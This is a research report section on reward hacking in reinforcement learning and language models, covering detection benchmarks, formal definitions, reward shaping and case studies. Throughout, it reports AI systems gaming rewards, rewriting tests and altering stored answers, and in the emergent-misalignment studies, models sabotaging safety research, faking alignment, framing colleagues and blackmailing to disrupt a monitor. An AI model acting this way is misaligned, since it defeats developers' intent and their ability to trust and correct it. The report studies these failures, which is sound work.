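Comparing records also helps language models detect reward hacking in code. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) presents 517 records of a coding assistant at work, 249 of them honest. The others cover 54 types of exploit, such as changing tests, writing code that works only on the known test cases, and raising a time limit instead of making a program faster. A language model generated the records, and software engineers checked them. GPT-5.2, the best of the models tested in January 2026, scored 45% when it judged records one at a time and 63% when it saw them in groups. Exploits were easier to find in groups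 with more honest records.

Deshpande and colleagues describe the 63% as the share of exploits detected, but by their definition it is an F1 score, which also penalises false alarms. The models had more trouble with exploits that depend on the meaning of the task than with those visible in the form of the code, while people did well on both. The researchers had asked for subtle exploits, so the scores may be lower than they would be on the exploits that training usually produces.

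In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) look for exploits before the real training begins. They train one language model, the Hacker, to get high scores from a fixed reward model. A small network, the Auditor, learns to recognise the Hacker's exploits from the reward model's internal activity. The Hacker loses reward whenever the Auditor detects a likely exploit, so each has to improve as the other does.

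The Auditor needs examples of exploits, but some of the Hacker's high-scoring answers may simply be good. Beigi and colleagues sort them with the score

S = (1 − C) × G

where G is how far the Hacker's answer outscores the answer that people preferred, relative to the gap between the preferred and rejected answers. C measures whether the Hacker's answer differs from the rejected one in the same direction as the preferred answer does, inside the reward model. If the rejected answer scores 2, the preferred one 4 and the Hacker's 8, then G = (8 − 4)/2 = 2. With C at 0.9, S is only 0.2, and the answer counts as more of what people liked. With C at 0.1, S is 1.8, and it becomes an example of an exploit. A truly better answer of an unfamiliar kind would also have a low C, so the method could end up discouraging the textual equivalent of AlphaGo's Move 37.

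In the real training, the policy receives the reward multiplied by A^γ, where A is the Auditor's estimated probability that the answer is genuine and γ sets how strict the filter is. With γ at 1, a reward of 8 becomes 0.8 if A is 0.1, while a reward of 5 becomes 4.5 if A is 0.9. Rewards must be positive for this to work, because an A of 0.1 would also shrink a penalty of −4 to −0.4.

These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B, one of three models tested. The sycophancy rate is how often the model abandons a correct answer when the user disagrees, and the gaming rate is how often it exploits the visible tests instead of solving a coding problem.

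| Measure | Before reinforcement learning | Reward model only | With KL penalty | Reward model retrained on the Hacker's answers | With Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy rate (%) | 34.1 | 67.6 | 53.8 | 43.1 | 36.4 |
| Helpfulness | 44.8 | 79.2 | 70.1 | 70.4 | 78.6 |
| Gaming rate (%) | 3.8 | 56.9 | 43.7 | 32.3 | 18.4 |
| Hidden tests passed (%) | 31.6 | 37.1 | 34.8 | 36.8 | 38.4 |

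Training on the reward model alone made the policy better at coding and far more likely to cheat at it. The KL penalty reduced both effects, as expected if it works like early stopping. The Auditor reduced the cheating while keeping the improvement in coding, and it did better than retraining the reward model on the same exploits. An Auditor trained on one kind of exploit also helped against others. Exploits can also spread from one kind of task to another.

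The gaming rate was still almost five times its level before reinforcement learning. The Auditor is also a learned judge that stays fixed while the policy trains, so the policy can optimise against it too. Beigi and colleagues expect it to remain reliable because the Hacker has already been optimised harder to evade it than an ordinary policy would be. How long it remains reliable probably depends on how far training goes, as it did with the reward models that Gao and colleagues tested.

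## Which of these behaviours are reward hacking

The robot that flings the cup is clearly reward hacking under the informal definition, which is gaining reward in a way that defeats the intent. The humanoid that throws its package is harder to judge, because it came closer to following its instruction than the benchmark's own policy did. Two formal definitions are more exact, and they classify some of these cases differently.

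### When two rewards disagree

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, define a relation between two reward functions. For a given environment and a given set of policies, R₁ and R₂ are hackable if the set contains two policies, π and π′, such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

where J₁ and J₂ are the expected returns under the two rewards. In other words, some change of policy raises one return and lowers the other. A tie under either reward is not enough.

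In the invented example of the robot and the cup of water, changing from carrying to flinging raises R from 7 to 9 and F from 0.9 to 0.95, but lowers the value to the person from 1.0 to 0.1. R and F are therefore hackable with respect to the intent. R′ is hackable with respect to F, because changing from flinging to hovering raises R′ from 9 to 12 and lowers F from 0.95 to 0. R and F are unhackable with respect to each other on the example's four behaviours, because both rank the behaviours in the same order, except that hovering and staying put tie at 0 under F.

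This changes if the robot can act at random. Suppose it flings the cup one time in five and otherwise stays put. This random policy averages 0.19 under F and 2.6 under R, while hovering gets 0 under F and 4 under R. The random policy does better than hovering under F but worse under R, so R and F are hackable.

Skalse and colleagues proved that this nearly always happens. Over the set of all stochastic policies, which choose actions at random with set probabilities, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if both rank all policies in the same order or one gives every policy the same return. The proof is short for an agent that can pick a policy at random at the start of a run and stick to it. Suppose one policy is best under both rewards and another is worst under both. Mixtures of the two cover every return in between, so any other policy has the same return as some mixture under R₁ and as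 some mixture under R₂. If these mixtures differ, one halfway between them has a higher return than the policy under one reward and a lower return under the other. In the cup example, hovering has the same return as a mixture with no flinging under F and as one with 37.5% flinging under R, so the two rewards disagree about whether hovering is better than any mixture with a proportion in between.

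The theorem still applies if we consider only policies that come close to the best proxy return, or only nearly deterministic ones, because both sets leave room for small changes in every direction, which is the theorem's only requirement.

With a finite set of policies, however, a proxy can be unhackable without being trivial or equivalent to the true reward. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A reward that counts the attic and bedroom but ignores the kitchen is unhackable, provided that the robot cleans each room fully or not at all. A reward that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms together. Skalse and colleagues also gave a proof that every finite set allows such an unhackable proxy. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026)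 slightly corrects this claim, which fails, for example, when there are only two policies. Two rewards that both distinguish between those policies either rank them the same way, which makes the rewards equivalent, or rank them in opposite ways, which makes the proxy hackable.

Almost every generated reward is therefore hackable with respect to the intent, but an agent trained on it will not necessarily misbehave. Skalse and colleagues say that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". The policies that the reward ranks in the wrong order may include ones that training never reaches. An agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change, so it hardly matters that a dishwashing reward would undervalue this. In the cup example, R and F are hackable, but an agent trained well on R ends up flinging the cup, which also has the highest F.

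The definition therefore can't distinguish the flinging robot from an agent that behaves well under an imperfect reward. Its practical use is to warn against certifying a reward function on its own. Skalse and colleagues recommend using learned rewards to produce a policy in a controlled setting, then validating that policy before deployment.

### Worse than a base policy

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, add a reference point, the base policy. Let P be the proxy and W the reward that expresses what the designer wants. P must first qualify as a reasonable proxy, which means that P and W are positively correlated over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Reward hacking then occurs when a policy π optimised for P satisfies

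J(π; W) < J(π_base; W)

so the designer would have done better to keep the base policy.

One of their examples is a simulation in which a few autonomous cars share a road with human drivers. The designer wants short commutes and rewards average speed, which correlates with short commutes when people drive normally. The trained cars blocked the on-ramps, so highway traffic sped up while the cars on the ramps stood still. The true reward fell from −2,280 under the base policy, which imitated human driving, to −57,380.

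The correlation condition excludes rewards that were never sensible, such as P = −W, which nobody would call a proxy even though optimising it makes things worse. The second condition excludes results that are mediocre but not harmful. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls this definition less strict than Skalse's.

In the cup example, R and F are hackable by Skalse's definition once the robot can act at random. But R is not hackable with respect to F by Laidlaw's definition, because the best policy under R also has the highest F, so no base policy can have a higher F.

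The thrown package is harder to classify. If the alignment rating measures what people want and the base policy is the one trained on the benchmark's handwritten reward, the throw is not reward hacking by Laidlaw's definition, although it breaks the instruction. Eureka's throwing humanoid had an alignment of 0.29, higher than the base policy's 0.04. The base policy also never delivered the package, so its success rate did not vary and the correlation that the definition requires is undefined. Against a base policy that already pushed the package properly, the same throw would count as reward hacking. The classification therefore depends on the base policy, and a reward search that starts from nothing has no obvious base policy.

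Where there is a natural base policy, the definition leads to a remedy. Laidlaw and colleagues proved that

gain in W ≥ (1/r) × [ gain in P − √((1 − r²) χ²) ]

Both gains are relative to the base policy and in units of its standard deviations, and r is the correlation between P and W. The quantity χ² is large when the new policy often does things the base policy rarely does.

For example, if the cup robot's base policy carries the cup 50% of the time, stays put 49% of the time and flings it 1% of the time, and each behaviour is treated as a single action, the correlation between R and the intent is 0.97. For a policy that always carries, χ² is 1 and the bracket is 0.72, while for one that always flings, χ² is 99 and the bracket is −0.79. A designer who maximised the bracket instead of R would prefer carrying, because the base policy gives too little evidence about flinging, but would still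 have to know or guess r.

In the traffic simulation, a penalty based on χ² raised the true reward to −1,150 at the best of several penalty sizes, which is better than the base policy. The KL penalty that developers use for language models compares only the actions in each situation, and Laidlaw and colleagues argue that the comparison should also cover the situations the policy gets into. A policy that gives a diabetic patient slightly too little insulin each time takes actions similar to the base policy's but leads to very different blood sugar levels.

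### CoastRunners and rewards for progress

People write hackable rewards too. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on *CoastRunners*, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course but none directly for completing it. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and repeatedly knock over three targets just as they reappeared. It scored on average 20% more than human players, despite catching fire, crashing into other boats and going the wrong way.

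Like the invented robot that hovered beside the table, the boat could repeatedly collect a reward meant to mark progress without making any. Krakovna and colleagues describe the points as reward shaping, which means adding rewards along the way to make a task easier to learn. They use the term loosely, because the agent had no separate reward for finishing the race, but the theory of shaping does explain why the boat went in circles.

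Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, asked which rewards a designer can add to a task without changing the best policy. Their answer uses a potential Φ, a function that gives every state a number, for instance for how close it is to the goal. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives an extra

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent gains by moving to a state with a higher potential and pays the gain back by returning. To see why the best policy stays the same, add up the extra rewards over a run that begins in s₀:

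[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

When the extra rewards are summed over a run, each potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so it cancels. Discounting shrinks the last term to zero if the run never ends. If the run does end, the final state must have a potential of 0 for that term to vanish. The only term left depends on the starting state, which the agent doesn't choose, so the extra rewards change every policy's return by the same amount and don't affect how the policies rank.

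In a lecture on the paper *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) gives the example of a bicycle rider who loses 1 per step and gains 100 at the goal, without discounting. If the designer adds 3 for every step towards the goal, a step forward followed by a step back gains 2 − 1 = 1, and the rider can repeat this forever. If the designer instead uses a potential that rises by 3 with each step towards the goal, the step back loses an extra 3, and the round trip loses 2, as it did before shaping. The first version happened in 1998, when Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated bicycle for riding towards a goal, without a penalty for riding away, and it rode in circles around its starting point.

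*Policy invariance under reward transformations* also proves a converse, that any other change to the reward, apart from rescaling, can make a worse policy optimal under the new reward in some environment, unless the designer knows more about the environment. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes such an exception for tasks that end. Its broader class of bonuses may depend on the whole history of earlier intrinsic rewards and still leave the best policy unchanged.

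Generated rewards rarely have the potential form. In many systems the generated reward replaces the task's reward, and a potential on its own would give the agent nothing to learn from because every policy would get the same return. Where the generated reward is added to the task's reward, the generator usually isn't constrained to use the form. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) had a language model write bonuses for small grid worlds with keys, doors and lava. They note that the code leaves out the discount factor and includes penalties for standing still, so the bonuses aren't guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged. Even a bonus that the agent can collect only once may change which route is best, and a bonus for every step can make it worthwhile to delay finishing. In one lava world, agents reached the goal in 64% of runs without bonuses and in 38%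 with bonuses that the model had written in a single attempt, though results varied widely between runs.

Novelty rewards don't have the potential-based form either, but *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) presents a way to convert any reward into an extended version of it. Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, use the form from the start. A small vision-language model compares pairs of images, a network learns a score from its choices, and the system maps that score to a potential between 0 and 0.9, where reaching the goal earns 1. Mistakes by the vision-language model should then slow learning without changing the best policy. However, *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) points out that a bad potential can steer exploration away from the useful parts of the environment and delay learning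 without limit.

Müller and Kudenko also observe that Motif's reward for NetHack was not potential-based and could therefore bias the policy. A potential-based reward would not have ruled out the hallucinated Oracle, however, because it preserves the best policy under the task reward even when the task reward is flawed. Here, the task reward was the same for a false Oracle as for the real one.

An agent may also fail to learn the best policy under a reward, even when that policy is sound. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) describes an earlier experiment with a handwritten reward for satisfying an agent's simulated needs. The agents learned to press a button that reset the needs with little effort, and they stopped solving their task, although solving it would have earned more reward. The new study searched for a better reward of the same kind in an environment without an easy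 reset. When the researchers then added one, agents trained on the winning reward did worse than agents trained on the task alone. The search could not have selected against this exploit, because a search can reject only exploits that are possible while it runs.

### Sorting the cases

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* also tested generated rewards on simulated care robots. One robot learned to scratch a patient's itch and scored well on the benchmark's reward, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms and enough to cause severe pain.

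The table groups this case and the earlier ones by what the reward differed from. Some projects had no F, so their rewards could differ only from the intent.

| Gap | Case | How people noticed | What fixed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| R against F | Empty maths answers that a judge accepted | Checks for known tricks | Blocking one trick, until the policy found another |
| R against F | Answers that praised themselves, under a planted bonus | A separate score without the bonus | Training without the bonus |
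| F against intent | Humanoid that crouched instead of standing up | Videos | A different F, but the humanoid then kept falling over |
| F against intent | Four-legged robot that dragged its hip | The real robot fell | Safety instructions in the prompt |
| F against intent | Humanoid that threw the package | Videos | Video review during the search, in part |
| F against intent | Care robot that pressed too hard | A second score, based on human preferences | None of the methods tested |
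| R against intent, no F | *Pokémon* agent that watched flowers | A look at where it stayed | A higher novelty threshold |
| R against intent, no F | Hand in front of the camera | After it had misled the people comparing clips | Visual cues for depth |
| R against intent, no F | Humanoid that hopped instead of running | A person watched each version | Written comments |
| R against intent, no F | Stories that ended in weddings | Reading the stories | Nobody pursued it |
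| Environment | Hallucinated Oracle | Watching the successful games | A check that excludes hallucination |
| Environment | Adversary that favoured one player | Training failed | An adversary that could not tell the players apart |
| Environment | Humanoid that moved on its hips | Foot contact close to zero | Nothing to fix, for its designers |
| Written by people | *CoastRunners* boat | It circled instead of racing | Proposals, such as learning from human players |

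The first group includes no searches that checked F, because such searches discard rewards of that kind. Both cases in the group had a better measure available, but training did not use it.

In most cases somebody noticed the problem by watching what the agent did, and a chart of the reward would not have revealed it. But some problems, such as a force of 3,000 newtons, can't be seen in a video. The two raters in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* judged whether robots had completed their tasks, and their ratings correlated with the benchmark score at 0.78 on tabletop tasks, but only 0.36 on care tasks and 0.26 on humanoid tasks. The table also makes watching look more reliable than it is, because it can't include behaviours that nobody noticed.

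*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), sorts cases differently, by what the policy exploits: surface features such as length, shortcuts in reasoning, the judge itself, or the environment. It puts camera-angle tricks under the environment, along with rewritten tests. This report's table lists the robot hand under the reward because the designers fixed what the raters could judge and left the robot's environment unchanged.

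The boundaries also depend on what counts as an exploit. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) tests current language models in a small grid version of the boat race. GPT-5-mini stepped back and forth between two squares, which the paper describes as an exploit. But it collected a reward of only 9.4 on average, while a Qwen model that completed laps collected 24.1 and also did far better on the hidden measure of progress. Because the Qwen model did better on both measures, the comparison doesn't show the reversal that Skalse's definition requires.

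### Can a reward generator game its fitness measure?

A reward search tries to maximise F(𝒜_M(R)), just as an agent tries to maximise R, so both definitions also apply to the search, with candidate rewards in place of policies. In the experiments with the four-legged robot, the reward found without safety instructions scored higher on F in simulation than the reward found with them, but of the two, only the reward found with safety instructions got the real robot to walk. This is a reversal in Skalse's sense. The reward found without safety instructions also did worse than the human-written reward, so it would probably count as reward hacking under Laidlaw's definition too, although the policy for the human-written reward had the advantage of training on varied physics.

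"Gaming" suggests a strategy, but a search can exploit a flaw in F without one. Singh and colleagues' program worked through a fixed list of rewards and kept the best, and any such program will favour candidates that score higher because of a flaw in F. A language model that reads the scores and rewrites the code could in principle aim at a flaw, but selection alone is enough to explain the dragging hip. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) treats reward hacking as a property of the evaluator and not of the agents, which avoids the question of whether an agent aimed at the flaw. This correctly identifies the evaluator as the thing to repair, but it leaves out a difference that matters for prevention, because a generator that aimed at flaws would find them in far fewer attempts than one that came across them by chance.

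There can be more than two levels. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* tried 24 configurations of a reward-design system on four tasks, looking for changes that raised the benchmark score. This was a search over reward generators, with the benchmark score as F. The two resulting systems ranked first and second among those compared, even on tasks not used in development, but neither was consistently both successful and natural on the care and humanoid tasks.

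People who write rewards by hand do much the same. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports what researchers said when asked how they had arrived at their rewards for self-driving cars. In all eight publications whose authors described the process, they had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the policy satisfied them, which made their own satisfaction the fitness measure.

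### Who specified the task?

The term "specification gaming" implies that somebody wrote a specification, which is only partly true even of *CoastRunners*. The game's developers designed the score to entertain human players, not to instruct a learning agent, and OpenAI adopted it on the assumption that it reflected the aim of finishing the race.

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, propose treating a written reward as evidence of what its designer wants in the situations the designer had in mind. For example, an agent can infer little about lava from a penalty on mud if the designer never thought of lava. A generated reward is weaker evidence. The odd reward of 1.0 that Singh and colleagues' search gave to a thirsty agent that had just eaten does not reflect anything a person wanted, so an agent that tried to infer a wish from it would go wrong. The evidence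 of what people want is in what they did choose, such as the prompt, the examples they compared or F.

Krakovna and colleagues use "task specification" in a broad sense that includes the training environment and any auxiliary rewards. In this sense, the people who ran the package experiment specified the task when they accepted the benchmark's test of success, even though GPT-5 wrote the reward.

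Some systems leave people even less to specify. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) presents LEARN-Opt, which generates the measures of success as well as the reward. The person mainly provides a description in words, and the generated measures may differ from it in ways that nobody chose.

The simulated foragers that evolved a liking for movement had no specification. Their restlessness wasted energy but did not go against anyone's intent, so it was neither "specification gaming" nor "reward hacking".

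## When unexpected behaviour is useful and when it is dangerous

People train agents partly in the hope of finding solutions they had missed. But training only raises a score, and it "does not distinguish between a brilliant insight and a clever loophole", as Dharna and colleagues put it. Lehman and colleagues (2020) documented both in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, an earlier collection of stories about artificial evolution. In one experiment, researchers wanted simulated creatures that walked well, so they selected those whose centre of mass moved quickly horizontally. Evolution produced tall, rigid creatures that fell over. Evolutionary search has also designed antennas good enough to fly in space.

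Krakovna and colleagues point out that even exploiting a loophole is a good sign to someone testing learning algorithms, because the agent has found a new way to achieve its objective. The loophole becomes a problem when someone wants to use the result.

### What move 37 supports

AlphaGo's move 37 is the usual example of why unexpected behaviour can be welcome. At the time, even people who had built the program could not tell whether the move was good. Marc Lanctot, who watched with colleagues in DeepMind's London office, recalls that their commentator, Lucas Baker, paused in surprise, then tried to work out the reason for the move. For the next hour or two, the group was unsure how the game would go.

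The result of the game settled the question. AlphaGo's training rewarded winning, which was what its designers wanted. Under such a score, a strategy that wins more often is better, however strange it looks. AlphaGo Zero, a later version that learned only by playing against itself, rediscovered the standard corner openings of human players during 40 days of training. It then dropped some of them in favour of its own, which professionals now study.

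Agents can behave in unintended ways even when the reward matches the goal. Jakob Foerster recalls training agents to win small battles in the computer game *StarCraft II*, without extra rewards for progress. The rewards rose, and the researchers thought training was going well until they watched the battles. The agents had learned to run out of the area in which the training software controlled them. The game's built-in program then took over their units and fought competently. As with AlphaGo, the aim was to win, but the researchers wanted the agents to do the fighting. AlphaGo could not hand over play in this way because it could only place stones on a board.

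Even a sound score can leave out how much risk a person will accept. Meta's program Diplodocus plays a version of the board game *Diplomacy* in which players cannot talk. When it played Germany, it built fleets instead of armies, which left its border with France exposed. Most French players did not attack, and the strategy worked very well. Markus Zijlstra, an expert who played against it, thinks that people could improve their average results by copying it. Zijlstra still avoids the full opening because it could lose a game that was otherwise going well. The program maximised its average result, but a person may care more about avoiding a disaster in the current game.

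### Surprise under a generated reward

Suppose, for illustration, that a search finds 100,000 strategies that no person would have tried. Ten score highly because they are real improvements, and another 100 score highly only because the reward is wrong about them. Someone who picks a surprising strategy with a high score then has a 1 in 11 chance of picking a real improvement. If the score is simply winning at Go, the reward makes no such mistakes, and every surprising strategy that scores highly is worth having. AlphaGo's move 37 is good evidence that a search can find real improvements that people would miss, but it isn't evidence about how many strategies score highly by mistake, which is usually more under a generated reward than under the rules of Go.

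Generated scores can still lead to discoveries when the results are checked exactly. In FunSearch, a system from Google DeepMind, a language model writes code that assigns a priority to every point in a high-dimensional grid. Another program uses these priorities to build a set of points. The goal, an old problem in mathematics, is to find the largest set in which no three points lie on a line. An automatic evaluator then checks that the set is valid and measures its size. The priority code does not train an agent, but it has much the same role as R, and the size of a valid set has the role of F.

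F matches the intent here, because mathematicians want a large valid set. FunSearch produced the largest improvement in 20 years to the known lower bound on the size of such sets. The researchers also read the code and noticed that it used only the remainder of a grid position after division by four, which suggested a symmetry. When they restricted the search to symmetric sets, FunSearch quickly found much larger ones.

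FunSearch also found loopholes. Alex Novikov, one of its developers, told Dharna and colleagues that FunSearch had located the correct answer in the computer's memory and changed it to make it easier to match. The mathematical check was sound, but the candidate programs could access the memory where the check stored its answer.

Some researchers think that fixed objectives are the problem. Stanley and Lehman (2015) argue in *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* that the steps towards a very ambitious goal rarely look like progress, so rewarding progress leads the search away from them. Dharna and colleagues therefore doubt that better proxies will be enough. Stanley and Lehman's argument is a good reason to reward novelty for a while. But the *Pokémon* agent that watched the flowers was following a novelty reward, and someone still had to decide that the novelty of animated water was not worth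 rewarding.

### Unread rewards and many candidates

Whoever writes a reward function by hand has also read it. Eureka trained up to 400 policies on each of 29 tasks, using up to 11,600 reward functions in total, and its search doesn't require anyone to read them. The penalty that encouraged faster spinning was in code that the researchers had chosen to print. A reward model is even harder to inspect because it has no written rules.

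Reading the reward function has limits too, because a missing term is harder to notice than a wrong one. Each term in the reward for the four-legged robot that dragged its hip looks reasonable. The fault was that no term covered the height of the torso.

The number of candidates matters because a search keeps the one with the highest F. If each candidate has a probability p of exploiting a flaw in F, and the candidates are independent, the probability that at least one of n candidates does so is

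1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 1%, the chance that at least one candidate reward produces an exploit is about 4% for the four rewards that a typical participant tried in the study by Booth and colleagues, 15% for one round of Eureka, and 98% for 400 candidates. If the exploit scores higher than the intended behaviour, the search will select it. A language model writes many of the candidates as variations on an earlier winner, so they are not independent, and the true figures could be higher or lower.

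Generating more candidates can also improve behaviour. When Lee and colleagues raised the number of candidates per round from one to eight, their humanoid and robot arm followed instructions better, because their F took account of how the robot moved. A larger search increases whatever F measures, so the danger is greatest when F is only a success rate. The humanoid that threw its package, for example, had a success rate of 95%.

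Wang and colleagues, in their survey of reward hacking, expect models to exploit rewards more as they become more capable and their training becomes stronger, because satisfying a flawed evaluator often takes less effort than doing the task. The NetHack agent may be an example, since earlier methods had not found the exploit it used.

But ability can also make cheating unnecessary. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, trained two small language models on programming problems and allowed them to change the tests. The models received a reward of 0.5 for code that compiled and another 3 for passing every test. At first they often rewrote the tests, but their own code failed the new checks. After about ten training steps they mostly tried to solve the problems. From about step 25 they went back to rewriting the tests, now replacing the checks with print statements, which always pass.

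The return to cheating depended on how much reward the models could earn honestly. The model with 4 billion parameters kept solving the easier problems and never went back to cheating, while the one with 3 billion solved fewer and did go back. When Wu and Tang limited how many correct answers counted in each step, both models returned to cheating sooner. Lyu and colleagues likewise found exploitation only on hard problems. A more capable model might therefore cheat less on a given set of problems, though developers tend to give more capable models harder ones.

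### Whether cheating spreads

A robot that learns to drag its hip learns only a bad gait, but a language model may learn more from a successful exploit than the exploit itself, because its training text includes a great deal about cheating and the sort of character who cheats. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a study by Anthropic and the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research. They told a pretrained model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, either in its prompt or through invented documents added to its training text, and then trained it by reinforcement learning in programming environments that Anthropic used for its own models.

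The model learned to cheat, as expected, but it also began to do things it had not been rewarded for. CyberScoop's *New research finds that Claude breaks bad* lists sabotaging safety research, cooperating with hackers, framing colleagues and pretending to be aligned. In one test, a hacking group offered to free the model from its constraints if it installed a back door. The model refused, but in its written reasoning it treated the offer as an opportunity and turned it down because of the risk of getting caught. According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, the model also wrote a deliberately weak misconduct detector when the researchers asked for help with the study's own code.

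Further training on human feedback made the model behave well in conversation but not in programming. Changing the training prompt worked much better. When the prompt presented reward hacking as allowed, the model still cheated but showed far less of the other misconduct. Strict warnings against cheating had the opposite effect. The proposed explanation is that a model with permission to cheat does not associate cheating with wrongdoing, so the cheating does not generalise to other misconduct. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) had described this method, inoculation prompting, a month earlier. They trained models on examples of bad behaviour with prompts that explicitly asked for it, and the models picked up less of the behaviour.

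Attempts to repeat the result have had mixed success. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, used the open models Olmo, whose training is fully public, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS. When the prompt described the cheats and asked the models not to use them, all the models still learned to cheat under most training settings. Wider misconduct appeared much less consistently. The table shows some of the more misaligned runs. In the test on framing a colleague, a trading assistant learns that its firm will expand AI trading if one more human manager breaks the rules, and it can invent a violation. In the test on disrupting a monitor, the model can use blackmail to stop the introduction of a system that would detect misaligned models.

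| Model | Source of the cheats | Framing a colleague (%) | Disrupting a monitor (%) | Average of six tests (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B | Prompt | 18 | 1 | 4.0 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | Prompt | 4 | 18 | 4.1 |
| Olmo 32B | Prompt | 27 | 7 | 6.4 |
| Olmo 32B | Documents | 25 | 9 | 6.3 |
| Olmo 7B | Documents | 65 | 4 | 12.8 |

The model with the highest average scored 65% on one of six tests, which adds 10.8 points to the average and accounts for almost all of it. A general turn towards misconduct should have raised its scores on most of the tests. The model also drifted slightly towards misconduct when trained without any opportunity to cheat, so cheating may not explain all of its increase. Neither GPT-OSS model learned to cheat from the documents alone.

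Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, got a clearer effect with Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. They used 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, which models could generally pass only by cheating, for example by ending the program before any test ran. They combined ten measures of misconduct into one score. Models that learned to cheat without permission scored between 0.25 and 0.36, while those given permission in the prompt scored about the same as models that never learned to cheat. The remedy therefore worked here, whereas Golechha and colleagues measured no benefit from it.

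Jose and Stastny then tried to give permission in advance. They trained the model on about 56,000 invented documents that described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The trained model praised reward hacking and defended it in debate. After it learned to cheat, however, it scored between 0.37 and 0.55, where higher is worse. All four of these runs scored higher than all five runs without the documents, which would happen by chance once in 126 times. The model's stated opinion of cheating therefore did not reliably predict how learning to cheat would affect it.

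Inoculation prompting may also hide some misconduct instead of preventing it. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) found that models trained with inoculation prompts behaved well on standard questions but not when a prompt resembled the one used in training. Even an innocent sentence of similar form, or one with the opposite meaning, could bring the misconduct back. The study used supervised training on examples, not reinforcement learning. The effect was weaker but did not disappear when the examples came from the model itself or included its reasoning, both of which are closer to how reinforcement learning works.

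Cheating can spread, but how far depends on the model, the prompt and the test. MacDiarmid, Golechha, Jose and their colleagues all told their models about the cheats beforehand, so their results may not apply to models that discover exploits unaided. Their rewards came from programming tests. A generated reward would have the same effect only if it taught a language model to cheat and the model recognised this as cheating.

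### The comparison with handwritten rewards

Handwritten rewards fail too, and if they failed just as often, none of this would count against generated ones. In another *StarCraft II* experiment, designers rewarded damage to enemy units, including damage to shields that grow back. Instead of destroying the units, the agents let the shields recover and then attacked them again. The measures people write for evolutionary search also fail. Bird and Layzell (2002) evolved an electronic circuit that was supposed to produce a steady signal, and scored it over periods of two milliseconds. The circuit evolved into a radio that picked up signals from nearby computers.

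Handwritten rewards also did badly in direct comparisons. On Lee and colleagues' humanoid tasks, for example, they rarely produced success. But an agent that can't do a task has little chance to do it in the wrong way. A fair comparison needs to use agents of similar ability and count unwanted behaviour as well as success.

The Gran Turismo study came close to this, because it measured collisions and time off the track as well as finishing position. All ten searches stayed within the limits taken from GT Sophy and its expert-refined reward when a researcher commented on the results, but only three did without comments. On this evidence, a generated reward can be as safe as a good handwritten one if someone watches the agents and can object to what they do.

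### Judging a behaviour

Knowing where a reward came from isn't enough to tell whether a surprising behaviour is welcome. Four questions help, each based on a way earlier cases went wrong.

The test is whether the person who set the task would endorse the behaviour on seeing it. A person has to judge this because Krakovna and colleagues found no objective way to separate ingenious solutions from exploits. But that person needs to see enough to judge well. People who saw the simulated hand in front of the camera from only one angle approved of it, and move 37 looked like a mistake to some of the best-informed people watching.

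Designers can test whether a behaviour is a good strategy or an exploit by closing the suspected loophole in the measure and training again. Only a good strategy should remain. The hallucinating NetHack agent failed this test once the environment stopped accepting hallucinations.

Unexpected behaviour is more useful if it also works outside training. Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained an agent to play *Doom* inside a neural network that had learned to imitate the game. The agent found ways of moving that kept the imitation monsters from firing, but these didn't stop the monsters in the real game. When a language model learns to cheat, however, the behaviour is worse if it carries over to new situations.

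What does an error cost? Suppose that accepting a good behaviour gains G and accepting a bad one loses L. Accepting is worthwhile only if the probability p that the behaviour is good satisfies

p > L / (G + L)

p has to exceed 50% if G and L are equal, and 99% if L is 99 times G. The larger the loss is relative to the gain, the stronger the answers to the other questions need to be.

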